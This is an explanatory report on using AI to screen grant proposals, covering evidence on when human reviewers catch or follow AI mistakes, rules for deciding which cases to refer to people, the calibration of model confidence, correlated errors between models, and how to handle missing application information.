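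For a time, a fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have given. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not catch every wrong score, but they were clearly not just copying what the tool showed them. A rewritten version of the study (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) calls their decisions to override wrong scores "corrective overrides".

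They had an advantage that the MIT Solve screeners lacked, because they knew what the caller had reported and the tool did not. A randomised trial in a large Colorado county suggests how much this matters. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could look up a score much like Allegheny's, but only for families chosen at random. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records to follow the 4,681 children involved. Nobody penalised workers for ignoring the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

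Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average effect that only just reached statistical significance. Workers chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more of them. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

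The teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than before. Their training had included examples of why the score alone was not enough. State law requires an investigation of a clear sexual abuse allegation, even if the child has no history and might therefore score low. A child with a long history might score high even when the new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. Grimon and Mills think workers with the score spent less effort piecing together a family's past and so had more attention for what had changed. They estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score alone would have done. This estimate relies on modelling because the county could not legally let the software decide.

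Other counties have seen smaller effects. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of teams discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, and found two decisions that changed because of a high score (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on old records and lacked context.

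*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records, the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but made no difference for higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of several of these tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, and so had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

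Workers who discount a score in this way will repeat few of its mistakes, but they will also benefit little when it is right.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

Before language models, some of the best evidence on overrides came from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms adopted the test. Managers could still choose a low scorer over a high scorer, but managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. The managers knew things about applicants that the test left out, but their mistakes or bias cancelled out any benefit from that knowledge.

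Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was more accurate. A person who is right less often than the software will usually make decisions worse by overruling it, unless she can tell which cases it gets wrong.

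People still find it hard to judge when to override an AI. Alex Moehring, interviewed in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), describes fact-checkers who did worse than the AI alone when it was very confident. They sometimes overrode it when its confidence was 95%. If a 95% estimate is well calibrated, overriding it without further information is a mistake 19 times out of 20.

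A later study of skin diagnosis suggests that people and software can be good at different cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image had atypical features or irrelevant content. Funders hope that human readers will similarly notice unusual proposals that a model misjudges. But the readers at "la Caixa" turned down two unusual projects that went on to win grants.

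It is also unclear whether human reviewers or the system judge grant proposals more accurately, because rejected projects seldom produce results that could show whether a reviewer was right to override the system.

### Why some reviewers notice and others do not

Much of the difference probably comes from whether reviewers had information that the system lacked. The Colorado teams had the caller's allegation, which the software never received. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 and the screeners read the same application, so a screener could weigh the contents differently but had little to add. According to a study that Zewe (2026) describes in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an assistant that repeats what a person already knows will not make her more accurate, and it can make her less accurate if she doesn't notice the repetition. For example, a former committee member checking a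 model trained on her own committee's scores may treat its agreement as a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own judgment.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes in some fields. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training in the skin study deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. At MIT Solve, expertise made little difference. Whether a mole is cancerous has a definite answer, and clinicians learn from finding it out. Reviewers rarely find out whether an application was "good enough", so they have fewer chances to learn when to distrust a recommendation.

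Experts may be especially easy to lead when several answers are defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis a dataset and an AI agent to help them write a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two reasonable methods, picked at random. The specialists, who did not know this, went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Judging the merit of a proposal is similar, because two competent reviewers can disagree without either making an error.

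Reviewers may also have little time. The MIT Solve screeners had two and a half minutes and worked alone, while the Colorado teams discussed each report and had to agree unanimously. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks and found that when screeners who were given the AI's reasons explored the application more, they were more likely to override its factual objections. It is hard to know whether exploring led to the overrides, because a screener who already has doubts will click around to confirm them.

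Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. A careful reader who spends ten minutes on each rejection will find a mistake about every hour and 40 minutes if one in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 hours if one in 200 is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable the AI, the more an organisation has to pay to keep people checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseeing AI wears down the abilities needed to do it, partly through tedium and fatigue.

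How rarely something appears affects whether people notice it, as well as how hard they try to find it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Reading a proposal differs from scanning a picture, but a reviewer who has confirmed 99 of the system's rejections in a row may well expect to confirm the next.

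An explanation can help reviewers catch an AI's mistake if it reveals a bad reason and they have no incentive to avoid reading it. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 generated its reasons by the same process as its recommendations, so the reasons could sound plausible even when the recommendation was wrong. In an experiment on loans, the explanations sometimes showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White, and participants who saw this overrode the AI more often. But *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations.

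Overriding the system can also mean extra work for a reader, who may have to write a justification or persuade a supervisor. In child protection the consequences are more serious, because a worker who dismisses a high risk score will face hard questions if the child is later hurt. A grant reader who wrongly confirms a rejection faces almost no consequences, since nobody is likely to find out, so she has a reason to agree with the system even when she has doubts.

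### Remedies and how well they work

The easiest remedy is to hide the AI's reasons from reviewers. At MIT Solve, this doubled the rate at which screeners rescued good applications. Other experiments provide weaker evidence that it helps. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people corrected 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. In a revised version, the researchers report that the differences between the kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance and conclude that no single kind works for every task.

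Hiding the model's reasons makes its decisions on grant proposals harder to check, because a reviewer who knows only that the model rejected a 40-page proposal has to search all of it for a problem. A funder could show her where to look without arguing for rejection, for example by citing the page where the budget exceeds the limit. The reasons seem fairly safe to show for factual criteria, since the MIT Solve screeners were no more likely to follow the model on those criteria when they saw its reasons.

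Another remedy is to have readers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for this, and the skin study's findings led to the same suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

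That may be good enough for someone checking rejections, since wrongly agreeing with the AI does more harm than wrongly disagreeing. The larger problem is time, because the reviewer has to form her own view of every proposal, which is the work the funder adopted the screen to avoid. The funder could reduce the time this takes by asking her for only a pass or fail and one sentence of explanation before it shows her the AI's recommendation.

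Paying people to be accurate helps to some extent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline to. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With the AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. A funder would find such rewards hard to set up, because it rarely learns whether a reviewer was right.

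Requiring written reasons is a common safeguard, but it is weak when the AI also supplies reasons. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked their specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own work than the agent's. A supervisor reading these justifications would have seen little sign that the agent had determined most of the analysis. Funders usually require reasons only from readers who override the AI, which makes agreeing even easier. Also requiring reasons from readers who confirm a rejection would at least make the two choices take the same amount of work.

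Planting known errors makes errors less rare for reviewers. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays, which keeps staff alert and shows managers which weapons each person misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short practice sessions worked. In these sessions, targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. They stayed watchful when they went back to pictures with few targets.

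A funder could test its readers by mixing unmarked proposals that passed the screen into the rejections, using more of them than "la Caixa" did in its trial. Those proposals go to full review anyway, so the experts' scores will later show which ones the readers should have kept. Old winning proposals would give faster feedback, although former committee members might recognise them.

Planted proposals also let a funder test its readers during live calls, but a reliable test needs a fair number of cases. If readers rescue 14 of 20 worthy planted proposals, their true rescue rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Each planted proposal takes as long to read as a real one, so adding one for every four rejections increases the readers' work by a quarter.

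## How a system can choose which cases to send to people

A funder whose staff cannot read every proposal needs a rule for choosing which ones they check. An obvious rule is to send them the cases in which the software's confidence is lowest. The funder must then decide how low that confidence has to be, and the rule works only if low confidence identifies the cases the software is likely to get wrong.

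### A rule based on costs

C. K. Chow developed the classic rule in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970. The first was about machines that recognise characters. Such a machine could name the character or decline to decide. Engineers call declining to decide the reject option, a term unrelated to turning an applicant down. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with basing the choice on the penalties for mistakes and referrals. If every mistake has a penalty of 1 and every referral a penalty of *c*, the machine should decide only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c*. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that *c* has to be below 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, because random guessing has an average penalty of only 0.5.

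In screening, the two kinds of mistake cause different losses. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is worthy, *R* the loss from a wrongful rejection, *W* the loss from a wrongful pass and *h* the loss from having a person read it. Assume for now that the reader is always right. The average loss is then *pR* for rejecting the proposal, (1 − *p*)*W* for passing it and *h* for referring it. Rejecting is better than referring when *p* is below *h*/*R*, and passing is better than referring when *p* is above 1 − *h*/*W*. The system should therefore send people the proposals for which *p* falls between these two thresholds.

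Suppose *R* is 20, *W* is 2 and *h* is 1, so that losing a worthy proposal is ten times as bad as sending reviewers a weak one. The system should reject below 0.05, pass above 0.5 and refer the rest.

| Chance that the proposal is worthy | Average cost of rejecting | Average cost of passing | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.60 | 1.94 | 1 | Reject |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1 | Refer |
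| 70% | 14.00 | 0.60 | 1 | Pass |

A proposal with a 10% chance of being worthy goes to a person, even though the software rates it 90% likely to be weak. A funder that referred only the proposals scored between 40% and 60% would send its readers the wrong ones.

If the cost of reading a proposal, *h*, exceeds *RW*/(*R* + *W*), which is about 1.8 here, referral is never the cheapest choice and nobody should read proposals at this stage. The system should then pass every proposal above *W*/(*R* + *W*), about 9%, and reject the others.

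The rule also requires an accurate *p*. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), anyone who knows the true probabilities has solved the problem. A funder, however, has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example, if 10% of the proposals to which the model assigns a 3% probability are actually worthy, rejecting them costs 2 each on average, twice the cost of reading them.

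### When readers make mistakes or run out of time

If the reader misses a share *m* of the worthy proposals and passes a share *f* of the weak ones, referring a proposal costs *h* + *pmR* + (1 − *p*)*fW*. With *m* at a fifth and *f* at a tenth, the range of *p* worth referring shrinks from 5–50% to about 7–14%. Most of the proposals worth sending to a perfect reader should then go straight to full review, because the check and her mistakes would together cost more than the reviews she saves.

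If she misses more than 35% of the worthy ones, the range disappears. The MIT Solve screeners who saw the AI's reasons missed 60% of the good applications it had wrongly marked down. On these costs, a funder whose readers miss that many should not refer any cases to them. Training may not fix this. Sandström and Thelwall cite evidence that reviewers disagree mainly because they have to weigh many different qualities in a grant.

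Readers may also have time for only 50 proposals, in which case they should get the 50 where reading saves the most. If the reader is always right, the saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus *h*, and it is largest at *p* = 9%, where rejecting and passing are equally bad. The funder can find these 50 by raising *h* until only 50 proposals fall in the range. At *h* = 1.5, for instance, the range is 7.5% to 25%.

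Choosing which cases to refer is easier in a call with a single deadline, because the funder can rank all the proposals before assigning any. A programme that accepts proposals all year has to decide whether to use a reader's time today or keep it for a harder case tomorrow. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each person in each batch of cases, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a given day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for referring a case depends on how many are already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets people's accuracy change as their workload builds up, so a referral may be less useful when the reader has already handled many that day.

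### Learning to defer

Even when it allows for mistakes, the cost rule treats the reader as equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose that a system learn which cases the reader handles well, an approach they call learning to defer. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its doubts. It should refer other cases more readily if the doctor knows them well.

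Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all mistakes are equally serious and referral carries no penalty, the system should refer a case exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a model is 70% sure about both a chemistry proposal and a linguistics proposal, so a rule based only on its confidence would treat them alike. If the programme's reader is right 90% of the time in chemistry and 60% in linguistics, the system should send her only the chemistry proposal.

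Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the referral rule together by treating "send to a person" as one more answer the model can choose. The model can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly. In their illustration, there are two groups of cases, and an expert classifies one large group perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups because it has to fit both, but a model trained to take account of the expert leaves the large group to her and learns the other.

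Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on data about whether defendants reoffended, with a second program standing in for the human. They gave this stand-in extra information, then reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations still did better than either alone, because the system referred more of the older defendants to the stand-in and fewer of the younger ones. When the stand-in was biased by race, the system compensated by referring the two racial groups at different rates. People who screen proposals are unlikely to have weaknesses this simple and consistent.

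A funder would have trouble learning where its readers do well, because it needs both their decisions and the right answers on the same proposals. "la Caixa" had both in its silent trial but not in its live rounds. Planted proposals would supply some of the missing answers.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

The easiest way to get a value for *p* is to ask the model for one. The model's answers are useful if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the proposals it rates at 20% turn out to be worthy.

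ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored them by average squared error, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access, and five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst one put nearly all its answers either near 25% or above 80%. This score rewards knowing the answer as well as knowing one's limits, so part of the best models' success is plain accuracy.

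Models also do worse on problems that nobody has solved before. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62% for the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, but it solved nine of them, or 10%. A flat forecast of 50% would have been more accurate. The estimates were still of some use for ranking the problems, since the model solved 24% of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 7% of the others.

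A funder can use a ranking like this to decide which proposals to read first. But the ranking doesn't show where 5% lies, and Chow's rule can't reject anything without that information.

Even ranking cases by a model's stated confidence can fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a question about authorship. In five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a user learned more from it about which model she was using than about whether the answer was right. The paper cites research suggesting that training models to imitate examples keeps them fairly calibrated, while training them with rewards makes them overconfident.

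Marking students' work is closer to screening, because the model applies written criteria to somebody's text. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models decide whether science answers met a marking criterion. About a quarter of the decisions were wrong, yet 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8, so a cutoff of 0.8 would have sent only one case in seven to people. If the larger models had to be right 90% of the time, they could on average mark 17% of the short answers in one dataset and 31% in another by themselves, but only 4% of the long chemistry answers. Proposals are even longer, and experts disagree about them more.

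A funder can correct inflated probabilities if it has records of past calls. If the model gave proposals a 30% chance of being worthy and only 15% of them were, the funder can treat 30% as 15%. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) similarly adjusted a grading model's confidence and let the model learn from teachers' corrections. The model then marked 35% to 65% of short answers by itself, and agreed with human markers about as well as an expert would. This kind of correction changes the probabilities but usually not the ranking, so it doesn't help a model that ranks proposals badly.

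The correction also stops being valid when the model changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one family of models moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Two models that tracked human marks equally well gave the same essays scores that differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A funder that replaced one with the other and kept its threshold could reject a very different number of applicants. The paper recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays to detect such shifts, and a set of 20 caught four of the five.

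### Running the same model again

A system can also run the model several times and send people the proposals on which its answers differ. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) tried this in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, using GPT-5.4 to screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 papers for a literature review. Two runs with identical instructions kept almost the same number of papers but disagreed on 94 papers.

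The researchers later confirmed that 316 of the papers were eligible. The first run had rejected 55 of these, and the second run kept 15 of the 55. If people had reviewed the papers on which the two runs disagreed, they could have recovered those 15, but they would not have seen the 40 that both runs rejected.

Two human screenings of the same papers missed 54 and 56 relevant papers, with only six in common. The true overlap is probably larger, because the researchers checked the full text only of papers that at least one of four screenings had kept, so a paper that both human screenings missed was counted only if one of the other two kept it. Still, people seem to have missed mostly different papers, while the model mostly missed the same ones from run to run. The lead researcher paired with one GPT-5.4 run missed nine.

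Running a model several times on the same proposal measures how much its output varies by chance, but a model that misunderstands a type of proposal will probably misunderstand it every time. In the grading study, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, so more than half of the wrong marks must also have been unanimous. The models' stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement between runs and used a fifth of the computing.

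Kaihua Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50 times on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least four-fifths of the runs gave the same answer, and 48% of those shared answers were wrong. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but no less accurate. These models are old, but a small check on three newer Anthropic models found the same overconfidence in the largest. Overall, agreement had a weak positive correlation with accuracy.

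Scoring each proposal several times can also flag too many cases. In the test by Thorne and colleagues, most of the variation in a model's scores for whole proposals was noise between runs, so nearly every proposal would have looked doubtful. Averaging the runs gives a steadier score, but *LLM Judges as Raters* points out that this score can be just as inaccurate.

### Comparing different methods

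Methods that work differently should share fewer mistakes than two runs of the same model. The Indian proposals can be used to test this, because the keyword lists and the language model screened all 959. The two methods agreed on 645, rejecting 495 and passing 150, and disagreed on the other 314. The funder could accept every decision on which they agree and have people read the 314.

Nagarajappa and colleagues do not break down the 495 by the committee's decision, but the keyword lists wrongly rejected only 68 proposals in total, so both methods wrongly rejected at most 68 of the same proposals. If people judge the 314 as the committee did, the funder loses at most 68 worthy proposals and possibly none.

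The published totals also show how often both methods were wrong on the same decision. The keyword lists made 183 mistakes and the language model made 271, for a total of 454. The methods disagreed on 314 decisions, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. The remaining 140 mistakes are 70 shared mistakes, each counted twice. So 70 of the 645 decisions they agreed on (11%) were wrong, compared with 19% of all the keyword lists' decisions. If the methods had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared about 54.

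With the costs from the earlier example and readers who make no mistakes, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Wrongful rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists alone | 0 | 68 | 1,590 |
| People read the disagreements | 314 | 0 to 68 | 454 to 1,678 |
| People read everything | 959 | 0 | 959 |

Reading only the disagreements costs less than reading everything if no more than 28 worthy proposals were rejected by both methods. That number would be about 37 if the methods made their mistakes independently, and their mistakes overlapped more than that. At these costs, the funder would probably do better to have people read all 959 proposals. The comparison also overestimates the readers' accuracy. If they miss a fifth of the worthy proposals they see, the total lost is between 49 and 89, which could be more than the keyword lists lose alone.

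Two language models are likely to share more mistakes than a model and a list of words. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models coincided more often, even when different companies had built the models.

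The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one funder's model marks an applicant down, another funder's model might too, even if the funders use different systems.

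A majority vote among models can discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. Sending people every question on which any model dissented would have caught nearly all of the group's mistakes, but it might have left people with a great many questions to answer.

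Some researchers who screen papers already use disagreement to choose which ones people should check. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) had two models judge abstracts separately and queued the ones they disagreed on for people to review. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends also using models to check human decisions, after models flagged several studies that people had wrongly excluded. A funder could use models to check the rejections its staff make by hand.

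### Unfamiliar proposals

A funder could also send people any proposal that looks unlike everything in the model's training data, whatever its score. A program can use the same kind of numbers as a classifier to measure how far each proposal is from the nearest past ones, then refer the most distant. This might have picked out the two unusual winners that the "la Caixa" readers turned down. But because those readers had already seen them, it would have helped only if the Foundation had sent such projects to full review instead of to those readers.

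Distance is a crude measure. An original idea written in standard grant prose may sit close to hundreds of ordinary ones, and a proposal sent to the wrong call may look highly original. How well the measure would work on real proposals is unknown. A model's stated confidence can reflect some gaps in its knowledge. When *ConfidenceBench* tested models on questions they could not possibly answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid, the better ones gave low confidence. Such gaps are harder to detect with a new kind of research project, because the model can usually find something familiar in it to judge. Gaps in the application itself are another warning sign, discussed in the next section.

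### Who gets referred

Sending doubtful cases to people can help some groups of applicants much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts, and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose in all five. On one task with pairs of sentences, when the models decided only the half of the cases with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

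On another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, abstention lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group. The more confident the model was about people in that group, the more often it was wrong.

A model can be confidently wrong when it relies on a shortcut that works for most cases. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model meant to detect the fluid can learn to look for the tube instead. It will then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has treated yet. Similarly, a model that screens grant proposals could learn that strong proposals report pilot data. In a field where pilot data are rare, it would give good proposals very low scores, so none of them would fall in the range that people read.

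Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires data on group membership, which a funder may not have or may not want to use. But a funder usually knows each applicant's field, and could have people read every proposal from the fields where the model does badly. By the logic of learning to defer, this makes sense only if the readers judge those proposals more accurately than the model does. If the readers share the model's bias, the funder would need to find different ones.

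### Confident mistakes

None of these signals catches a mistake that the software makes confidently and every time, and that other software makes too. Lowering the rejection threshold catches some of these mistakes, but people reach the most confident ones last.

Confident rejections can be safe, and a funder can check whether its own are. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on waste heat in cities, used a language model to screen papers and had it rate its confidence as low, medium or high. People read all of the low-confidence rejections. The model screened the other 2,497 rejections again and upheld 2,343 of them. People then checked a random sample of 150.

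None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant, which puts the share of relevant papers among such rejections below about 3%. The researchers let the high-confidence rejections stand. Nine of the 60 sampled medium-confidence rejections looked possibly relevant. None of the nine was relevant in the end, but the researchers read all the remaining medium-confidence rejections.

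Judging whether a project deserves money is harder than deciding whether a paper is about a topic, so a funder cannot assume that its model would do as well. But it could check by auditing the proposals below its lower threshold. With the costs used above, automatic rejection makes sense only if fewer than one in 20 of those proposals are worthy. If the audit finds clearly more, the funder should correct the model's probabilities and send more of these proposals to people, even if the model is confident.

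## What a system can do when information is missing

How a funder should respond to missing information depends on why it is missing and whether it could change the decision. If a proposal scored badly only because the model never received one of its pages, a single email can sometimes fix the problem.

### Why information goes missing

Suppose a geologist's proposal contains no pilot results, the findings of a small early study. There are several possible reasons:

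- She forgot to attach them.
- Her project is an archive search, for which a pilot makes no sense.
- She ran a pilot, disliked the results and left them out.
- She never ran one, perhaps because nobody would pay for it.
- She included the results as a chart, and the software that turned her PDF into text dropped the chart.

Emailing the applicant would solve the problem if they forgot an attachment, but not if the results are missing because the pilot never took place. If the software lost a chart that the applicant submitted, the funder already has the information and needs to fix its own process.

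Such losses happen easily. When Thorne and colleagues prepared six British computer science proposals for a model to review, timetables were often stored as images, so they rebuilt them as text tables. They also had to restore hyperlinks by hand. Their section-by-section system left out letters of support, which they considered administrative. A screening system that did the same might mark a proposal down for lacking evidence of a partner's commitment, even though the funder had the partner's signed letter. Staff can catch some of these losses by comparing the text the model received with the original file, starting with any image that produced no text.

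In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished gaps in data that are unrelated to the missing values from gaps that depend on them. If a faulty upload page deletes every tenth applicant's pilot results, the gaps are unrelated to how good the results were, but if applicants leave out results that disappoint them, the gaps depend on how good the results were.

The reason results are missing affects how well a funder can estimate them. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have strong pilot results worth 12 points out of 15, and 40 have weak ones worth 4, for an average of 8.8. If a random fault deletes some results, the rest still average about 8.8, which is a fair estimate for the lost ones. But if half of the applicants with weak results leave them out, the 80 remaining results average 10, while the missing ones are worth 4.

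Many gaps depend on something the funder can see. For example, applicants from small universities without a grants office may forget attachments more often, so the funder can base its estimate of the missing information on other applicants from small universities. The funder cannot tell from the proposals alone whether people are hiding weak results, because the comparison requires the missing results. To find out, the funder could ask a random sample of applicants with gaps for those results and compare them with what others submitted.

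### Seven ways to handle a gap

| What the funder can do | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|
| Ask the applicant | Losing people who miss the message, or letting some improve their proposals after the deadline |
| Look the information up | Using an old record, or one that belongs to somebody with the same name |
| Decide on the rest | Overlooking something that would have changed the decision |
| Impute a value (fill the gap with an estimate) | Treating an unusual applicant as a typical one |
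| Carry the gap as a range | Leaving many cases undecided |
| Refer the case to a person | Having her guess, with no more information than the system had |
| Reject the proposal as incomplete | Losing a good project over a slip |

When software decides on the rest of a proposal, how it handles the missing part can change the result. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and passes those with at least 60. The geologist's missing pilot results would be worth up to 15 points, and the other parts of her proposal score 52 out of 85. If the software simply adds up the points, she gets 52 and fails. If it scales 52 out of 85 to a score out of 100, she gets 61 and passes. A programmer may decide her case by using one of these methods without realising that there was a choice to make.

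Imputation also decides the outcome without anyone noticing. If the software gives her the average of 8.8 points for pilot results, she passes with 60.8. But if most applicants with gaps are hiding weak results worth 4 points, a better estimate of her total is 56, and she fails. Some benefit agencies have similarly filled gaps by averaging people's incomes. A funder should label any imputed score as an estimate, because reviewers will otherwise take it for a real one.

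Rejecting incomplete proposals takes little work and treats all applicants with the same gap alike. It makes sense if the missing item is essential and is listed as required in the call for proposals, and if the form warns applicants before they submit. Otherwise, rejection depends mostly on whether applicants have help with paperwork.

### Working out whether the gap matters

The funder can work out the lowest and highest possible totals instead of guessing the missing score. The geologist has 52 points and could gain up to 15 for the pilot, so her total could fall on either side of the pass mark of 60. The missing score wouldn't affect the decision if she already had 63 points, because she would pass even with zero for the pilot, or if she had 40, because full points would take her only to 55. In general, a missing score can change the decision if the known score is below the pass mark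 but full points for the missing part would reach it. Here that means a known score from 45 up to just under 60.

This test works only if the missing part can do nothing but add points. A missing ethics approval could rule out a proposal with 63 points, and a missing methods section could also change how a reader judges the budget and timetable. The range should be wider if the known score varies between runs of the model. If that score can move by four points either way, 63 is no longer safe. When proposals compete for a fixed sum, there may be no fixed pass mark, so the funder has to compare the geologist's range with the scores of her closest rivals, some of whose proposals may also be incomplete.

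For cases inside the range, *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes a further measure called the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stay the same if the missing facts became known. The geologist needs eight of the 15 points, so if 70% of comparable applicants got at least eight, there is a 70% chance that a decision to pass her would stay the same once her missing results were known. That may be good enough for a pass, since expert reviewers can still turn her down later. A funder should want much better odds before rejecting somebody on incomplete information. The estimate is too high if comparable applicants with weak results tend to hide them.

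### When asking is worth its cost

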